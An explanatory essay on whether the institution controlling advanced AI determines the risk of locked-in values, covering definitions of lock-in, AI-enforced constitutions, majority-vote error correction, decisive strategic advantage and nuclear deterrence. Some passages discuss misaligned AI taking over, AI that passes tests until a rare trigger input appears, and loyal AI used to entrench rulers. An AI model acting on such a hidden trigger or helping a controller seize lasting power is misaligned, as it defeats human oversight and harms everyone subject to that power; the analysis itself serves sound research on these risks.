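# Whether the institution controlling advanced AI determines the risk of locked-in values

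## What locked-in values are and why the controller of AI might matter

Value lock-in is an event after which all the powerful actors in a society hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and are very unlikely ever to adopt values outside it. No past ruler or movement has locked in values for the whole world, partly because leaders die, their successors think differently and rivals interfere. Advanced AI might remove those obstacles, since AI systems do not age and their owners can copy them exactly. Whoever controls the most capable systems might then decide which values govern society for a very long time. Candidates include a private company, a single state, a coalition of democracies and a body open to every country. Researchers disagree about how much the risk of lock-in depends on which of them has control.

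Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful work at least as well and as cheaply as people. Some researchers use a lower threshold, such as outperforming 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks (MacAskill and Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

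In an intelligence explosion, AI would speed up AI research so much that its capabilities would rise very fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that research done by AI would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. In their illustration, history from 1925 runs ten times as fast, so astronauts walk on the Moon by mid-1929 and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Human deliberation and institutional timetables would not speed up to match, so a body in control of AI might have only days for decisions that would normally take it months.

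Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its controller intends. Nobody has yet found a general way to do this. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2023 report by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, published by the research organisation Forethought, warns that if developers keep building more capable systems without one, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world. It would then hardly matter which institution had nominally been in charge. The choice of controller matters mainly if alignment succeeds. Success also carries a risk, because an aligned system would reliably do what a bad controller wants too.

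### Two definitions of lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define global value lock-in by comparing the time before and after an event. Before it, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will adopt values from outside it. A lock-in that eventually ends still counts if it lasts for at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is.

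The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term differently. In *The Precipice* (2020), he describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change, and writes of humanity "getting locked into a bad set of futures". In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, he gave the example of "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has risen to global power and humanity may never escape.

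Ord's definition of lock-in and the one by Finnveden and colleagues can give different results for the same case. Suppose a single, unageing ruler commands every army and police force on Earth through obedient AI systems, and has imposed one religion on everybody. The ruler could end the policy tomorrow with one order, but anyone who knew the ruler well would think it very unlikely that the order would ever come. The religion is plainly locked in under the definition by Finnveden and colleagues, because the only powerful actor left is very unlikely to adopt other values. It is doubtful whether Ord's wording covers this case, since the ruler could change the policy with no effort.

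Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), regards cases like this, where those in power could change society but won't, as some of the central ones a definition should include. Finnveden and colleagues add a practical reason to talk about how likely change is rather than whether it is possible. Calling a change impossible requires saying who would be unable to make it. This is unclear when those in charge include AI systems designed to dislike certain changes, because it is hard to say whether such systems are unable to make those changes or just unwilling. Estimating how likely a change is doesn't require settling that question.

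The definition of lock-in affects how one judges a proposal for governing AI. The proposal's defenders may correctly say that the governing board could always revise the AI's goals. This answers the worry that the goals would be impossible to change, but the board might still never change them.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of defining lock-in by likelihood. The definition groups a rash leader who fixes a personal best guess about society with a thoughtful society that has reflected for a long time and is still willing to change its mind, but probably won't. It therefore doesn't determine whether a particular lock-in is bad.

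### Rulers, values and procedures

Arguments about lock-in often don't distinguish between permanent rulers, permanent values and permanent procedures. Holden Karnofsky's definition, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, covers both who is in power and which religions or ideologies dominate. Either can change without the other. A world dictator who could hold office indefinitely might still, as MacAskill notes, reconsider what is worth pursuing or hand power back. Values can also outlast everyone who first held them. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into its Constitution, and those values have survived, modified but recognisable, through about two and a half centuries of changing governments.

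The same Constitution contains a nearly permanent procedure. Each state has equal voting power in the Senate, so Wyoming counts for as much as California. *The Contradictions of James Madison and, Therefore, of American Constitutionalism* points out that a more proportional arrangement would need the unanimous consent of the states. The rule determines whose agreement a policy needs without committing the country to any particular policy, and it applies whatever Americans come to believe about fairness.

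MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than the persistence of any individual or regime. He counts any rules the values include for their own revision as part of those values. If he is right, limiting every director of an AI project to a four-year term could still leave most of the danger in place when the first director is allowed to give the AI permanent goals.

Permanent rulers are closer to what other researchers call extreme power concentration. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses that phrase for a scenario in which AI lets a small group severely disempower most people in a way that becomes structurally entrenched. Such a group might have no fixed ideology, and values could also become locked in without anyone seizing power. MacAskill suggests that once people can choose the preferences of the AI systems and children that come after them,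 they may pass on the moral norms of the day and so end the gradual change in views between generations.

### Why some permanence might be good

The usual case against fixing values is that every generation so far has been wrong about something important. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of AI systems trained in the 1960s, which would have carried that decade's moral defects without many people at the time seeing a problem. The proposed Corwin Amendment to the US Constitution, which *The Unamendable Corwin Amendment* dates to 1860, would have barred any later amendment that gave Congress the power to abolish slavery. It never took effect, but its drafters tried to protect a grave wrong from ordinary politics with the same kind of device that other drafters use to protect rights.

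Still, few people want everything to stay open. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights as something worth securing for a very long time. They also think some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from becoming permanent later. They consider it plausible to have an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. *What Is Lock-In?*, an essay from the group Formation Research, offers a narrower candidate, a permanent rule against banning criticism, which would leave every other arrangement open to challenge.

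MacAskill has called this the lock-in paradox, in which society must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson argues that a central power strong enough to restrain competition between nations, or to protect a long period of moral reflection, could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. This objection applies more strongly to some proposals than to others. Limiting each country's population, an idea MacAskill also raises, would require an authority above all countries, whereas a single country can guarantee free criticism within its own borders, although that would not help people elsewhere.

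### Controllers, accountability and singletons

The controller of advanced AI is the person or body that can set and change the goals of the most capable systems, which may not be the legal owner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) observes that the first project to build AGI would have to decide what constitution or specification to align it to. The most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the final say on unclear passages and amendments. Whoever has that final say is the controller. If the board merely approves what its chief executive decides, the chief executive is the controller. This is a case of capture, in which real control passes from the body that formally holds it to a small group or one person.

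Accountability is the power of others to question, overrule or remove a controller. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the political scientist Mark Bovens, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an electorate. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes its reasons for every change to its AI, but answers to nobody who can reverse the change, meets only the requirement to explain itself, which is the easier part.

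Rulers have always depended on people willing to obey them. *Extreme Power Concentration: A Map and Research Directions* notes that soldiers could refuse an order and officials could stall, and argues that AI agents could be far more loyal. This is the main reason to suspect that the controller's character and obligations will matter more than those of past rulers did. A president with an automated army would lose the unwritten checks that a human army provides and be subject only to those that somebody had deliberately built in.

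Much of the literature imagines the extreme case in which one controller stands above all others. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls this a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that enforces itself because everyone gains by following it. A singleton can contain great variety, as a liberal state does.

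Bostrom's case for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as dangerous arms races. The case against it is that "All the eggs are in one basket." When a single country today adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene or overtake it, and more successful societies offer a model for reform. None of those remedies would exist under a bad singleton. Bostrom also thought that a singleton might be permanently stable once formed, but a stable government can still change its values. For example, a world republic could last for a million years and vote in a new outlook every century. We therefore can't infer much about value lock-in from the fact that a plan would create a singleton unless we also know what kind of singleton it would be.

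### Four questions and three rival answers

Anyone judging a proposal about who should control advanced AI has four questions to answer, in this order:

1. Can a controller make values last for a very long time?
2. Can one controller gain enough power to impose its values on everyone else?
3. Would a controller with that power want to fix its values?
4. Does the type of controller change who really decides?

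If the answer to the opening question is no, the other questions become much less urgent, because later generations could undo whatever the controller did. A no to the question about power is less reassuring. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no country today earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 percent, so power would have to be distributed very differently before a controller could impose its values on everyone. But MacAskill points out that individual countries could fix values inside their own borders, and that this could last if they kept a stable share of world power. A harmful lock-in could also happen without anybody wanting it. *What Is Lock-In?* summarises several bleak futures that Ord describes, including one that a small group enforces against everyone else's wishes and another that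 hardly anybody wants but that people cannot coordinate to escape. Replacing the controller might prevent the first of these without affecting the second.

Three rival answers run through the debate about controllers:

- The controller's identity decides the risk, as *AGI and World Government* tentatively implies in arguing that the first AGI project might turn into a de facto world government and that a coalition of democracies would then be a safer owner than a company or a single state.
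- Technology and competition decide it whoever is in control, a view that draws support from the judgement in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) that competitive pressures have largely determined history so far, although the survey thinks advanced AI could change this.
- The rules that bind the controller matter more than its identity, which is close to the position of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI power is automatically safe and that the consequences depend on accountability, contestable decisions and institutional constraints.

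These views lead to different predictions. Suppose a company and an elected government each build AGI under the same charter. The same court can halt either project, the same outside board can dismiss the head of either, and neither institution can rewrite its AI's goals alone. If the risk depends on who controls the AI, the two projects should still differ considerably in risk, perhaps because the government also commands an army. If it depends on the rules, the projects should be about equally risky, and a government without such a charter should be more dangerous than a company with one. If it depends on competition, the charter may not matter much, since a rival that accepts fewer restraints could overtake both projects.

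## How a controller could make values last

Rulers who wanted their values to outlive them have had to rely on written instructions and human successors. Written instructions record too little, and successors have views of their own. For example, nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology raises. Finnveden and colleagues argue that with AGI, an institution could instead use AI systems that hold its founders' values in detail and act on them. They think such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

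### An institution run by AI

The controller would start by storing its values in an AI system. Before taking up its role, the system could spend a long time asking the founders how they would want a rule applied in unusual cases. It could also keep a large amount of data about them and later use it to predict their views on questions nobody had raised. If scientists learn to reproduce a human brain in software, the controller could store the founders' minds. The values could be as specific as reverence for one religion or as open as a requirement that citizens decide all major questions by vote.

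A digital AI system consists of discrete numbers, so a computer can copy it exactly. Hardware faults occasionally change a number. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and use the value that most of them contain. The chance that random damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. The same method can protect calculations. Several machines perform each small step, and their most common output becomes the input for the next step. The hardware has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations to keep the error rate constant. An earthquake could still destroy every copy in one building, so the controller would spread copies around the world.

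The controller would then delegate enforcement to aligned AI. In MacAskill's version, an AGI's goal is to enforce a constitution. The AGI could run the country itself. Alternatively, all military and police AIs and robots could obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal ones, and refer disputes to the AGI.

Error correction can't prevent every change in values, because a working AI has to keep learning. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, new experiences may shift them. To correct this, the controller can reload the original system and have it check the working ones. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

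The freshly loaded original would know nothing about recent events, and a poor briefing could mislead it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest loading many copies, giving each one the evidence and arguments in a different order, and letting them discuss the case. It is a warning sign if the verdict depends on the order. It is also a warning sign if a less experienced copy reads a fair summary of an experienced system's reasoning and concludes that the system has broken a rule it should have kept. If an AI engineer needed years to master its subject, copies of it that had spent much less time on the subject could supervise it, and would have to approve each new design. Resetting minds like this could be seriously wrong if AI systems have interests of their own, but that might not stop an unscrupulous controller.

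Some arguments might unsettle every copy that considered them. A controller that feared this enough could keep its systems away from such arguments, or stop philosophical inquiry altogether. It could even halt technological progress to prevent new kinds of dilemma. Even incoherent values might survive that way, but a civilisation that stopped inventing too early might be unable to leave Earth before the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

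### Majority votes and shared errors

Finnveden and colleagues propose using majority votes to guard against drift that is effectively random. Suppose five AI reviewers each judge wrongly in 1 percent of cases, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least three of them err on the same case. There are ten possible trios, and each has a one-in-a-million chance (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) of all erring together, so the majority errs in about one case in 100,000.

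Now suppose the reviewers share a blind spot that misleads all five in one case in 200, and each also errs independently in about one case in 200. Each is still wrong about 1 percent of the time, so testing them one by one would not reveal the blind spot. But the majority now errs in about one case in 200, which is 500 times as often as before, and even a thousand reviewers with the same blind spot would do no better.

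*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. If each of N voters is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between two voters, the share of voters who are right has this variance:

p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, the variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ, so it shrinks towards zero if ρ is zero but not if ρ is positive. In the blind-spot example, ρ is about 0.5, so the five reviewers reduce the variance less than two independent ones would, and no number of such reviewers could do much better than two independent ones.

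Current language models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

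Copies of one model may be especially prone to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among models that shared a developer or base architecture, and also among more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. One model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around their average, but they all shared any error in that average, so a vote among fresh copies would remove the random variation and leave the shared error. Choosing more varied reviewers helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, but the largest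 reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions.

These studies measured mistakes about facts and estimates, so their findings might not apply to loyalty to a set of values. A shared error also wouldn't necessarily make values less durable. If every copy misreads the constitution in the same way whenever it starts up, the misreading could last as long as the institution, locking in values the founders never intended.

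### Four past sources of change

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons governments have failed to last: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion. AI could weaken each one.

Military defeat ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Foreigners can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave its government a reason to rearm. A controller with far better military AI than anyone else could deter or defeat invaders, and a world government would have no foreign rivals.

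The economist Bryan Caplan regards succession as the key to how long totalitarian regimes last. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death. In extracts from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan describes a dilemma for such regimes, which need successors who still believe in the system. Contact with freer countries demoralises those successors, but cutting off contact leaves the regime dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government.

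Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought ageing mattered much less. In the interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), he described a statistical model of how age affects a leader's chance of losing power. Authoritarian leaders held power for about 12 years or more on average, and in the model, ending ageing added only about four years. Sandberg said that relatively few dictators die at home in bed and that most fall to the dangerous people around them. Caplan, by contrast, gave an unageing Stalin an 80 percent chance of still ruling Russia.

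Sandberg's estimate is somewhat reassuring about life extension, but less so about AI. It is an average, and a single exceptional ruler who had already eliminated every rival might be enough to cause a very long lock-in. It also comes from regimes whose generals and police chiefs were people with their own ambitions. Ending ageing adds little to a dictator's rule when such rivals are likely to seize power first. If loyal AI systems replaced them, ageing would make up much more of the remaining risk to the dictator's rule, and ending it could add far more than four years.

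AI could also solve the succession problem without keeping the ruler alive. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes an AI system that controls a state's military and surveillance and keeps pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator dies. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who trains an AGI to imitate him closely and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

To succeed, a rebellion needs soldiers and police to join it or let it happen, or it must be strong enough to defeat them. Loyal AI forces would not join, and a controller with enough of them could also watch everybody else. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power probably similar to that of a human brain, and computing has historically become at least six times cheaper every decade. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that a dominant institution could afford to assign one AI to watch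 each person, though they doubt it would need to. According to 80,000 Hours, technology may also help resistance movements share information more easily.

New technology has changed values by favouring some ways of life over others. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, the point at which people or AI systems have invented every major technology. It could weaken earlier if one coalition is already dominant and can produce as many loyal AI workers as it likes. Such a coalition is unlikely to lose to a weak faction just because a new invention suits that faction's values.

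### Lock-in escape velocity

A controller wouldn't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a controller uses a short hold on power to secure a longer one. For example, the leaders of a new world government might entrench themselves for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. Finnveden and colleagues add that such a controller could put off most of the cost, as well as the decision about which values to fix. It might first make itself hard to remove and then become surer of its values over the following centuries, so there might be no single moment at which lock-in happened.

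If a controller's first period of control lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the last, 17 periods add up to more than a million years. With a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, the controller has about a 17 percent chance of surviving them all. If its risk of failure instead starts at 10 percent and halves each period, its chance of never failing is about 81 percent.

It is doubtful that a controller could use 20 years in power to secure another 40. Past dictators also used their time in power to secure more of it, and 80,000 Hours observes that no oppressive regime has remained unchanged for more than a century or so. To reach escape velocity, a controller has to improve its means of entrenchment faster than new threats appear. AI might make that possible, but it isn't guaranteed.

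MacAskill suspects that a controller could reach escape velocity today, meaning it could hold power long enough to gain the means of holding it even longer, before the technology for permanent lock-in exists. If so, a safeguard that applies only once AI can enforce a constitution indefinitely could come too late, and limits on a controller's first few years would matter more.

### Feasibility, likelihood and Hanson's reply

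Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that extremely stable institutions are feasible, and only briefly discuss whether anyone would build one. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. This estimate covers only totalitarian regimes that emerge, dominate at least a substantial part of the world and then entrench themselves indefinitely, so it leaves out gentler forms of lock-in. MacAskill's estimate is broader. He expects the range of values the future might have, measured as its variance, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

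Finnveden and colleagues consider the case for feasibility solid on preserving information and on defending a dominant institution against outside disruption. They are less sure about alignment and about preventing drift, because they cannot identify and rule out every way an AI's values might change. They are most confident that a controller could make values last for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stopping progress altogether.

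The argument assumes that somebody solves alignment, although according to the paper, solving a relatively simple version of the problem would be enough. The AI would need only roughly human ability, and its values would only have to be close to the founders'. A dominant institution could also ban competing AI, which would let it use very slow and expensive methods to check its own.

Testing can miss an AI that behaves well until it sees an input that is easy to recognise but that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system whenever such an input appears, or examining its internal workings for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could develop AI transparent enough to examine in this way.

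Moral reflection might also limit which values can last. If there are moral truths that careful reasoners eventually discover, institutions that kept reflecting might converge on similar values, whatever values they started with. In that case, only institutions that refused to investigate certain questions could preserve any values they chose.

Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that immortality produces stable values or world domination. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep changing it and it "consistently rots". It is also easy to imagine a world where immortals compete and none dominates. Hanson therefore thinks the lock-in argument depends on a very sudden jump in AI ability letting one power take over, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even that power would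 face alien rivals in roughly a billion years.

The design by Finnveden and colleagues addresses part of Hanson's objection, since it relies on resets, supervision and tests as well as immortality. Hanson's examples also involve people who could change the organisation or the software from within, which the design aims to prevent. His alien rivals matter little, because a lock-in of a few million years would end long before they arrived. His point about competition is stronger. If a controller with serious rivals freezes its technology, keeps resetting its best systems or avoids unsettling ideas, it risks defeat by a competitor that does none of these things.

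### Lock-in with and without a dominant controller

Some of the steps need a dominant controller and others don't:

| Step | What the controller needs |
|---|---|
| Store values, copy them and reload the originals | AGI and secure computers, even in one country |
| Delegate enforcement to loyal AI | Control of one country's army and police, or a treaty that both sides can verify |
| Use very slow methods of alignment and testing | Dominance, or rivals that accept the same delay |
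| Halt technology or philosophy everywhere | Authority over the whole world |
| Keep outsiders from interfering | Dominance, or a lasting advantage for defenders |

A treaty would work much like the constitution in MacAskill's example. Two countries would write down their terms, and each would align all its military and police AIs with those terms. Each would have to confirm that the other had done so, which would require much better methods for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings. Such treaties could prevent wars, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that one could last indefinitely even if both countries came to regret it.

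Values could also persist without central enforcement if territory became much easier to defend than to conquer, a condition known as defence-dominance. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. If defenders still had the advantage at technological maturity, conquest might stop changing political regimes. Each country could then keep whatever values its rulers had fixed.

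Settling space might create this condition on a much larger scale. If star systems are very easy to defend, the groups that first receive them could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output could send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The craft could carry an AGI and robots able to build an industrial base on arrival. Groups could therefore start dividing up space soon after an intelligence explosion.

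The rule for dividing up star systems would have lasting effects, because even if owners later traded or gave away some systems, the eventual distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. If star systems go to whoever arrives first, the groups most powerful at the time will keep them. A private company that launched early could then hold its systems as securely as a government could, even if it had never ruled anyone on Earth. An auction would favour the richest, and a formal allocation scheme could rest on a mistaken idea of fairness.

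## Whether one AI project could gain the military power to dominate

Some ways of locking in values, such as halting technology everywhere, would require power over everyone else. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that is large enough to allow complete world domination. A project could have such an advantage and never use it. Researchers disagree about whether any project could gain one, particularly while its rivals have nuclear weapons.

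### Bostrom's argument from lead time

Bostrom compares the leading project's head start over its nearest rival with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a summary of the relevant chapter, reports that the leader in his historical examples was a few months to a few years ahead. A project with a six-month head start would finish a week-long takeoff before its rival began, but in a 30-year takeoff the rival would stay close behind, reaching each stage six months later.

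A takeoff of intermediate length can still open a wide gap. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast, and the leader reaches that speed in January and its rival in July. In those six months, the leader makes five years of progress at the old rate. The rival then works at the same speed but remains six months behind, so its army may face equipment five years ahead of its own, measured at the old rate. If research on both sides later runs at a hundred times the old rate, a six-month lag will equal 50 years of progress by the same measure.

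The gap also depends on whether ideas spread to rivals and whether governments regulate the leader or confiscate its gains. Bostrom thought that large powers expecting an intelligence explosion might monitor AI projects or take them over, so the institution that builds the decisive system may not end up controlling it. Grace adds that AI systems could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if the copies work for many different owners.

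Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who contributed an opposing view to Grace's summary, argues that new technologies usually spread before a small group can dominate with them, because even a group with a better method does less research than the rest of the world combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. A state or very large company that spent $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold rise to reach the same output.

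A commenter objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world, since it could concentrate on defeating armies or stealing what others make. Christiano replied that a company that rich would be more likely to have its assets taken by force than to take other people's.

### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake in it

Christiano expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this for the sake of argument, but still estimated at least a 30 percent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

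Kokotajlo argued from how quickly weapons have gone out of date. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Kokotajlo acknowledged that these comparisons are rough. An army sent back from 1939 would soon need fuel and spare parts that the industry of 1910 could not supply in quantity.

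He also had to explain how a project could keep its lead. In his model, every project can use published discoveries and keep its own discoveries private. The leader has the most private discoveries, so it can stay ahead without doing more research than the rest of the world combined. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on people and human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb.

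Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that his "big mistake" was to confuse a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If all projects hoard all their ideas, the distance between the cars grows, but a car that joined three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, and the lead in distance grows slightly while the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

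For example, suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. Public research then speeds up for everyone, and the rival gains 300 ideas a year. The same 90 ideas now give a lead of less than four months. To match a 30-year lead from the slower period, the leader would need 900 hoarded ideas, but it has few more than the original 90.

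The mistake does not undermine the earlier example of the six-month head start, during which the leader's own AI sped up its research and nobody else had anything similar. A short head start can become a large gap in capability if the leader keeps its best systems private and they do most of the important work. But if most of the speed-up comes from published methods and AI that anyone can buy, rivals accelerate at nearly the same time.

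Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of a few months to a few years would probably be decisive in such a world, and that leads of this length are fairly common, but he is unsure whether a project could maintain one. He suggests that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years probably could. He imagines the corporation taking control of the US government through technologically enhanced lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it. He reports that Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think a company could.

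### What the Gulf War shows

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* attributes much of the idea's recent influence on AI policy to a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His main historical comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

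How long a head start would have to be depends on how much AI speeds up research. The table shows how much progress, measured in years at the old rate, the leader makes before its rival starts to speed up:

| Head start | Research 10 times as fast | Research 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |

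If progress were ten times as fast as before, whoever controlled the AI would need a head start of two to three years to match the coalition's lead over Iraq. These figures hold only if nothing leaks and military technology advances as fast as AI research, which may not be true.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a large army can't make up for badly outdated equipment with numbers, but much weaker evidence that an AI project could dominate the world. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition already had large quantities of advanced weapons and people trained to use them, whereas an AI project with new designs would still have to build everything. The coalition also had the limited aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. Controlling a country is harder than defeating its army. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 with far better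 technology, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Loyal robots could make an occupation easier to sustain, but the project would have to build those too.

### Nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear weapons too. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

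Such an attack would have to defeat mutually assured destruction, in which each side could still devastate the other after suffering a nuclear attack. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, mutually assured destruction requires that a country's leaders be able and willing to order retaliation, that enough of its weapons survive, and that those weapons be able to do harm the attacker cares about. An attacker could therefore escape retaliation by killing the leaders before they give the order, destroying every launcher, or building a reliable missile shield.

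*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the attacker's decision as a formula. V is what the attacker gains from a successful first strike, π is the chance of success, D is the damage it suffers if the strike fails, and I is a cost it pays either way. A strike becomes worthwhile when:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose the victim has 300 warheads, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 300 is only about 5 percent. If a single surviving warhead counts as failure and I is negligible, the prize must be worth about 19 times the damage from retaliation to justify the attack. At 99.9 percent per warhead, the chance of stopping them all rises to about 74 percent, and the prize need only be worth around a third of the damage. A small improvement in an already excellent attack can therefore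 defeat deterrence. A single flaw that disabled every launcher at once would be even more dangerous, because the attacker wouldn't have to find the weapons one by one.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could make an attacker confident enough to launch a disarming strike on a nuclear rival. He argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania and the research organisation RAND, that nobody could test such a strike under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and prepare other ways of delivering a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a country with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear rival. He worries more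 about AI helping individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US policy group, is less reassuring. It argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with better AI could then quickly build what it needed for a disarming strike, without any exotic new weapon, while weaker rivals struggled to build countermeasures. But a rival only slightly behind could also build cheap decoys and extra launchers, and the attacker still could not rehearse the strike. The argument is therefore most convincing for a large lead that lasts for years.

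*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that deterrence would not restrain a race to AGI the way it restrains nuclear war. A country that waits in a nuclear standoff survives, but in the paper's model of the AGI race, waiting does not reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, and whoever comes second is completely dominated. This result assumes that AGI would overcome the loser's nuclear weapons, which Fearon disputes.

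A controller able to disarm its rivals might still choose not to. In the late 1940s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons, and several senior officers advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Eisenhower objected to the expected death toll, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

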